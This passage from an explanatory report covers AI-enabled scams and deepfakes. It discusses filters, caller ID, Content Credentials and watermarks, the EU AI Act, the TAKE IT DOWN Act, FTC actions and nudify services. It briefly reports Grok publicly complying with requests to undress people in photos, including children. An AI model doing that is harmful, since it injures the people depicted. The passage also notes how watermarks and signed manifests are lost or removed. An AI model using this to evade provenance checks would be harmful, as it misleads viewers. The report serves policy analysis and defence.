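| Email authentication, signed caller ID | Sender's domain or phone company | Nothing directly |
| Traceback, duties on phone companies | Route of the call | Nothing directly |
| Bulk-sender rules, alerts on calling patterns | Volume | A better-targeted campaign can be smaller |
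| Bank delays and refunds | Payment | A persuasive scammer may talk a victim past a warning |

There is good evidence that older content filters struggle. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial security system, it flagged one. Phone researchers face a similar problem. *Robocalls* (2026) describes a 2023 project that collected 232,723 robocalls on phone lines set up to receive them and extracted their content. Such a line can capture a whole recording, but it may capture very little from an AI agent that waits for a reply.

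But AI can also help defenders by reading messages. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, on 381 emails. It classified 97.25 percent correctly and never mistook a legitimate email for phishing. A scammer can change every word but still has to get the reader to click, pay or reveal something, and a model that can interpret the text can look for that request. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) applies the same idea to phone scams, using a model designed to infer the criminal's script from the conversation.

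Filters work less well when the scammer's request comes late in the conversation. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that popular safety filters detected none of the AI conversations in a romance-scam experiment. Most of what a romance scammer writes in the first week is ordinary friendly chat, so there is little for a filter to detect.

Errors also matter more at scale than in a test. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, a perfect score could still hide a true error rate of up to 0.8 percent, or eight lost messages per thousand. People often mistake harmless emails for dangerous ones too. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tests an AI agent that sorts employees' reports of suspicious emails for security staff. It found that only 11 of 93 randomly chosen emails reported by Microsoft employees were malicious. An agent that filters out the harmless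 ones could let staff reach the dangerous ones sooner.

Email providers already scan the messages they deliver, but software that looks for scams in phone calls has to listen to private conversations. Barrington and colleagues point out that monitoring every call would create new privacy concerns, and that detecting a fake voice during a call remains technically hard.

### Controls on identity, volume and payment

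The German trial supports the idea that identity checks depend less on content. The emails varied in wording but reused sender details, and Czybik and colleagues say a filter could have caught them by the senders' names. An attacker can change these details too, but each new identity takes some effort and starts without a good reputation.

A control that AI does not weaken can still be ineffective. TNS found in the first half of 2026 that 17 percent of calls confirmed as spoofed carried an A-level attestation, the grade that should rule out spoofing. TNS also saw scammers using cloned voices of relatives and AI-scripted calls about tax refunds. Better AI did not cause the false grades, and fixing them would work equally well against human callers.

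More persuasive scams can make volume controls less effective, because a campaign can succeed with fewer messages. The German trial sent 3,310 tailored emails in total, fewer than the 5,000 a day at which Google's stricter rules for bulk senders begin. The effect is probably smaller for phone calls, because a caller still has to dial many numbers to find someone who answers and stays on the line.

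Payment checks depend least on a scam's content, because the victim has to send money whatever the scammer said. But about $659 million of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, or 74 percent, came from complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency, compared with 54 percent of all losses. Card networks cannot close a criminal's cryptocurrency wallet, and Britain's refund rule excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. A bank may still see the victim's first transfer to an exchange, which may be the last chance to stop the money.

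## The same tools applied to deepfakes and AI developers

A scam email or a robocall with a cloned voice has to pass through an email provider or a phone company. A *deepfake*, an AI-made image, video or recording that shows a real person doing something they never did, can spread through any website or messaging app. It can also hurt someone even if nobody believes it or loses money. Even so, the measures against deepfakes resemble those against spam and robocalls.

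| Spam and robocalls | AI-made images, video and voices | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Email signatures, signed caller ID | Content Credentials, watermarks | Camera makers, AI companies, platforms |
| Duties on phone companies | Removal of intimate images within 48 hours | Websites and apps that host users' content |
| Checks on a phone company's customers | Consent checks, liability for suppliers | AI companies |
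| Disconnected hosts, closed bank accounts | Domain seizures, loss of hosting or card payments | Courts, hosts, app stores, card networks |

### Signing a picture

Content Credentials are signed records of where a media file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google, publishes the standard for them.

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the C2PA standard, the camera computes a digital fingerprint of the image and stores it in a record called a manifest, along with details such as the time and the camera model. It signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches it to the file. If the photographer crops the picture, the editing software adds a second signed manifest that lists the crop and refers to the first. A viewer's software can then recompute the fingerprint, check the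 signatures, and check whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on the C2PA's trust list. An AI image generator can attach the same kind of record, labeling the image as AI-made.

A valid signature shows who made the record and that nobody has changed the file since. It does not show the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photo of a screen showing a deepfake. Signers make mistakes too, as phone companies do when they give spoofed calls an A-level attestation. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera had not taken.

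The manifest is extra data attached to the file, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms strip such data when they compress uploads.

### Hiding a mark in the pixels

A watermark is part of the content itself. In a simple version, the software makes each pixel one step brighter or darker, on a scale of 0 to 255, following a secret random pattern. The detector knows the pattern and calculates

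score = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)

Here n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, x̄ is the average brightness, and wᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the pattern. In an ordinary photo, the pluses and minuses cancel and the score is close to zero. The score's typical chance error is σ/√n, where σ is how much brightness varies across the picture. With a million pixels and a σ of 50, that is 0.05. A watermarked picture scores about 1, or 20 times the chance error, though no viewer would notice the change.

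Resizing or cropping the picture shifts the pixels out of line with the pattern and defeats this simple detector. Commercial systems such as Google DeepMind's SynthID therefore use trained neural networks to add and detect watermarks that survive common edits. But a detector usually reads only its own company's watermarks, and a company that published its secret pattern would help forgers erase or copy it.

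Watermarks also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. In the original code for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, adding the watermark was a separate step that users could delete.

### What a missing label proves

In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it did so in the description. The same month, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that it had posted 516 AI-made items on large platforms, which labeled about 30 percent of them. Those results are more than a year old, and the platforms may have improved since.

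Few cameras sign their pictures either. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign every photo taken with the standard camera app, and Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold some cameras that can. Most phones in use at the time, including iPhones, could not.

At these rates, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 pictures on a site are AI-made, and the site labels 30 percent of those and none of the real ones. It labels 90 pictures and leaves 910 unlabeled, including 210 that are AI-made. An unlabeled picture then has a 23 percent chance of being AI-made, compared with 30 percent for any picture on the site. If the site labeled 95 percent of the AI-made pictures, the chance would fall to 2 percent.

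Gmail could require authentication because a shop can fix its email settings in an afternoon. Nobody can go back and sign ten years of family photos, so a platform that rejected unsigned pictures would reject nearly everything. Phone calls fall between these cases, since about half still arrived unsigned in August 2026. For now, labels mostly help with pictures whose makers did not mean to deceive anyone, such as a joke that strangers repost as news.

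### Europe makes marking compulsory

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. Businesses and other professional users must also disclose deepfakes they publish. A teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate has no such duty, because the Act does not cover personal use.

The disclosure duty has applied since August 2026, according to Usercentrics, a company that sells privacy software. The marking duty was due to start then too, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed it to December 2, 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the European Commission had proposed a longer delay, until February 2027. According to an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, cited by Tech Jacks Solutions, the delay covers only systems already in use before August 2. On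 that reading, a new image generator released in September had to mark its pictures at once, while the older ones that most people used had until December.

The rule lag is more than four years if counted from 2022, when image generators became widely available. Lawmakers had seen the problem by April 2021, when the Commission's first draft required people to disclose deepfakes. Three years of negotiation and a two-year transition account for most of the delay. The effect lag has just begun, and the Act cannot make someone with an altered copy of an open model turn the watermark back on.

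### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, covers sexual images published without consent, whether real or AI-made. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, and platforms had a year to prepare, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

If a woman finds a fake nude picture of herself on a forum, she can send the forum a signed request that identifies the picture, gives her contact details and states that she did not consent. The forum must remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies, as the National Law Review explains. If the forum does nothing, she cannot sue it under the Act, but she can complain to the FTC, which can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

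The duty covers websites and apps whose main purpose is to host users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish such images. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) calls this definition broad, although email services are exempt. Each request binds only the platform that receives it, so a woman whose picture is on 20 sites must find and write to all 20, much as people must opt out of lawful advertising company by company. StopNCII, a voluntary British service, reduces the work by sending a fingerprint of the image to participating platforms, which can then block matching copies.

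The rule lag depended on where the victim lived. Deepfake pornography first attracted wide attention in December 2017. The federal criminal ban took about seven and a half years, and the platform duty took a year longer. But Virginia had added deepfakes to its intimate-image law by July 2019, and IAPP now reports criminal rules in almost every state.

### The first cases

The FTC began with warnings. Its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, shortly before the platform duty took effect. A day after the deadline, the FTC sent letters to 12 "nudify" services, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. It did not claim that the Act bans the tools, but objected that the sites gave victims no way to request removal. A site could fix that by adding a request form, and a site that deletes each picture after the customer downloads it might not be a covered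 platform.

Prosecutors went further in June 2026 with the first domain seizure under the Act, described in the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had told American investigators about CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of politicians, athletes, journalists and other women. A federal judge issued a warrant for the domains. The investigators shared their evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. As with the Rustock botnet, the authorities could remove the service without first winning a trial. Nobody has published how many of the images reappeared elsewhere.

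Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler, an Ohio man, was sentenced to 15 years in September, the first sentence after a conviction under the Act. Strahler had sent women threats and AI-made pictures of them in sexual acts, and he had posted more than 700 images on a site devoted to child sexual abuse. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child abuse, so the new offense accounts for only part of the sentence. Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes, but he would have faced serious charges even without the Act, which gives some support to Dickinson's view that general law already reaches most wrongdoing.

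### The free-speech objections

Cole also reports that online speech advocates and First Amendment experts fear the 48-hour limit will lead to censorship. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith owes nothing, but one that wrongly refuses a request can owe $53,088. Even if a moderator thinks a request has only a 1 percent chance of being valid, refusing it carries an expected cost of up to $531, while granting it costs nothing. Unlike American copyright law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act neither lets people contest a removal nor penalizes knowingly false claims.

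The risk varies by picture. A moderator can see that a photo of a clothed politician at a rally is not an intimate image and reject the request in seconds. Consensual pornography is harder to judge because the moderator can't tell from the picture whether the people in it agreed. A person who regrets publishing a lawful picture, or a rival who wants it removed, could send a request that looks much like a victim's. Automated filters that match known copies could then repeat one mistaken decision thousands of times.

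The criminal part has stricter requirements. For images of adults, a prosecutor has to show that the person is identifiable and did not consent, that the subject is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. A court can consider those points over months, while a moderator has two days. Requiring platforms to let the person who posted the picture appeal would lower the risk of wrongful removal, and the picture could stay offline during the review.

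### Holding suppliers responsible

The removal duty applies once someone has published an image. The FTC has also considered rules for companies that supply the tools, starting with impersonation scams. Its impersonation rule, begun in December 2021 and finished in February 2024, bans posing as a government agency or business, for example with a lookalike web address.

Impersonation scams were already illegal as deception, so the rule lag for the conduct was zero, but there was a gap in the remedy. In April 2021 the Supreme Court sharply limited the FTC's power to make defendants repay their victims. Nearly three years later, the new rule restored a way to recover money for victims of impersonation scams, as the FTC explained when it adopted the rule.

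On the same day, the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover impersonation of individuals, such as a scammer cloning a relative's voice. It also asked whether to hold companies liable for supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, a customer is using for impersonation. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* notes that this could reach AI platforms and payment processors, but that nobody could predict what "reason to know" would mean in practice. Phone companies face similar uncertainty because the FCC has not defined a "high volume" of illegal calls.

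The FTC held a hearing on the extension on January 17, 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. The agency appears not to have adopted the extension since. Fraud by impersonating individuals remains illegal, but the gap in the remedy for it is now more than five years old.

In a September 2026 notice, the FTC (2026) turned to online platforms instead, asking whether to change the rule because of how platforms choose who sees an advertisement. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that platforms profit from this targeting "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". An advertising platform is closer to a phone company than an AI developer is, because it has a contract with the scammer, takes the scammer's money and delivers the message.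 The notice is only the first step in making a rule. The first impersonation rule took 26 months from that stage, and at the same speed a new one would arrive in late 2028.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

The FTC has also tried to hold an AI company responsible under its general power over deceptive and unfair practices. Rytr sells a writing assistant that could draft customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that this gave users the means to deceive shoppers, and a December settlement banned Rytr from offering the review feature. A year later, after a change of administration, the agency canceled the ban, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports.

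The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that courts have accepted claims against suppliers over a customer's deception when the supplier provided deceptive marketing material, sold an inherently deceptive product, or knew or had reason to know that the buyer would use the product to break the law. The new commissioners found that none of these applied to Rytr. Its tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any deception. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had argued in his 2024 dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers.

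The comparison with pencils is weaker for an online service, because a pencil maker never learns what its customers write, while Rytr's records showed how many reviews its users generated. Someone who generates thousands of reviews probably hasn't bought thousands of products, though the user might be an agency that drafts for many clients. The order is more convincing when it requires evidence that the reviews caused harm, since the FTC had not alleged that any false review reached a shopper.

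The FTC's reasoning still allows cases against companies that know what their customers are doing. Traceback gives phone companies that knowledge, since every company on a scam call's route gets a notice. AI developers get no regular notices of this kind, so they can more easily say they did not know about misuse. An agency could require developers to accept abuse reports and act on them, but that would work only for services the developers run themselves. The Rytr reversal also shows that orders like Rytr's give both sides little protection, because a later commission can withdraw them without any change in the law.

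### What voice-cloning companies check

Before cloning a voice, a company can ask for proof that the speaker agreed. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025. With four of them, made by ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, its researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio. These four companies relied mainly on the customer's statement that they had the right to use the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had added steps that made cloning without consent harder.

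A ticked box is the same sort of safeguard as the general promise Lingo Telecom accepted before it signed the fake Biden calls. A better check is to have the speaker read out a sentence the software has just made up, since a scammer is unlikely to have a recording of it. A scammer could still pass by using a good clone made with another program, so the check mainly stops people who have no other cloning tool. It also blocks some legitimate uses, such as restoring the voice of a patient who can no longer speak.

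Companies can also act after the fact. ElevenLabs suspended the account of the person who made the clone a few days after the New Hampshire calls, once the security firm Pindrop traced the audio to its software. This was fast and close to a traceback, but it depended on a famous victim, a public recording and a company that kept records. The FTC still has no rule requiring consent checks, nearly four years after newspapers began reporting scam calls with cloned voices.

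### Banning "nudification" tools

Europe has gone beyond labels and removal. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. The ban came through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, one of its negotiators said Parliament had "fought for the ban".

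Shortly after the Commission made its proposal, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began asking it to undress people in photos. Grok complied in public, and some of the people were children, as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount on the law and technology site Techdirt. The rule lag was about eleven months from that episode, which is fast for the EU and was possible partly because Parliament already had a suitable bill under negotiation. The lag was more than seven years from 2019, when an app called DeepNude first made the technique notorious.

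The European rule covers the tool, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly covers publication. If a man makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody, he has not published anything, but the service he used may have broken the European ban. Minnesota passed a similar ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick, who has no sympathy for such apps or for Musk, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects courts to find it unconstitutional.

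Ordinary photo editors can also produce fake nudes, which makes it hard to decide which tools to ban. A ban on everything capable of making one would cover most image software, much as Duguid's proposed definition of an autodialer would have covered most smartphones. Developers could evade a ban limited to tools sold for that purpose by removing the word "undress" from their advertising. A workable compromise is to require reasonable safeguards from general image services and ban services that market the abuse. Courts would then have to decide which safeguards are reasonable.

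### Where the comparison with phone networks fails

A foreign robocall reaches an American phone through a gateway provider, and the FCC can order every other phone company to stop taking that provider's calls. Making a picture with AI doesn't require a company in that position. Someone can download an open-weight model once, disconnect from the internet and make as many pictures as they like without any company seeing their prompts. Withdrawing the model from a download site does not delete the copies people already have.

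The picture can then spread by many routes. For example, one user can post it on a platform, and another can save it and send it to a private group in an encrypted app whose operator cannot read the messages. Each transfer removes evidence of where the picture came from, and no company has to keep records like the billing records that make robocall tracebacks possible.

Phone rules also depend on facts that are easy to check. Regulators can look at records to see whether a customer agreed to recorded calls, and an unassigned number is invalid for everybody. Judging whether a picture is abusive requires knowing who appears in it and whether they consented. Partial blocking also helps less with pictures. Blocking 95 percent of a robocall campaign spares most people the annoyance, but a single picture passed around a school can do most of its damage in a day.

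### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

The argument for other control points is that most people who make fake nudes use a website or an app instead of running their own models. These services need hosting, a way to sign in, visitors and usually payment. In July 2025 Indicator examined 85 nudify sites, which it estimated might earn up to $36 million a year together. It found that 62 of them used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare, and that Google's sign-in system worked on 54. This reliance on a few companies resembles the spam trade, in which a handful of banks handled payments for 95 percent of the advertised goods.

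Withdrawing a service that a site depends on has worked on a large scale. In December 2020 Pornhub deleted millions of videos from unverified users, days after Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on its site. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 and blamed the loss of a "critical service provider". Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act but the president had not yet signed it, so the coming law may have influenced the provider. Inconvenience is also a stronger deterrent here than it is against professional spammers. A teenager who can make a fake in two minutes on a phone may not bother if it takes a powerful computer and an evening of setup.

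Sceptics can point to the McColo shutdown, after which spam recovered in four months and criminals built sturdier systems. A nudify service can move to a host abroad or take cryptocurrency, which French police seized in the CFAKE case. Free tools need no payments. Amazon and Cloudflare serve millions of customers and may not know what a site does until someone complains. Card companies also tend to cut off whole categories of business, which can cost lawful adult performers their income without a hearing.

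The two sides are describing different offenders. Suppliers can probably do a lot against commercial services, which need customers to find them and pay. They can do little about a stalker who makes deepfakes on his own computer, or a propagandist who needs only one convincing video. Voice-clone scammers can also work on a private computer, but they still have to phone the victim, so the controls on phone companies and banks continue to apply.

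American law can do little about images that never leave a private computer. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The defendant, a software engineer, still faces charges of producing and distributing such images.
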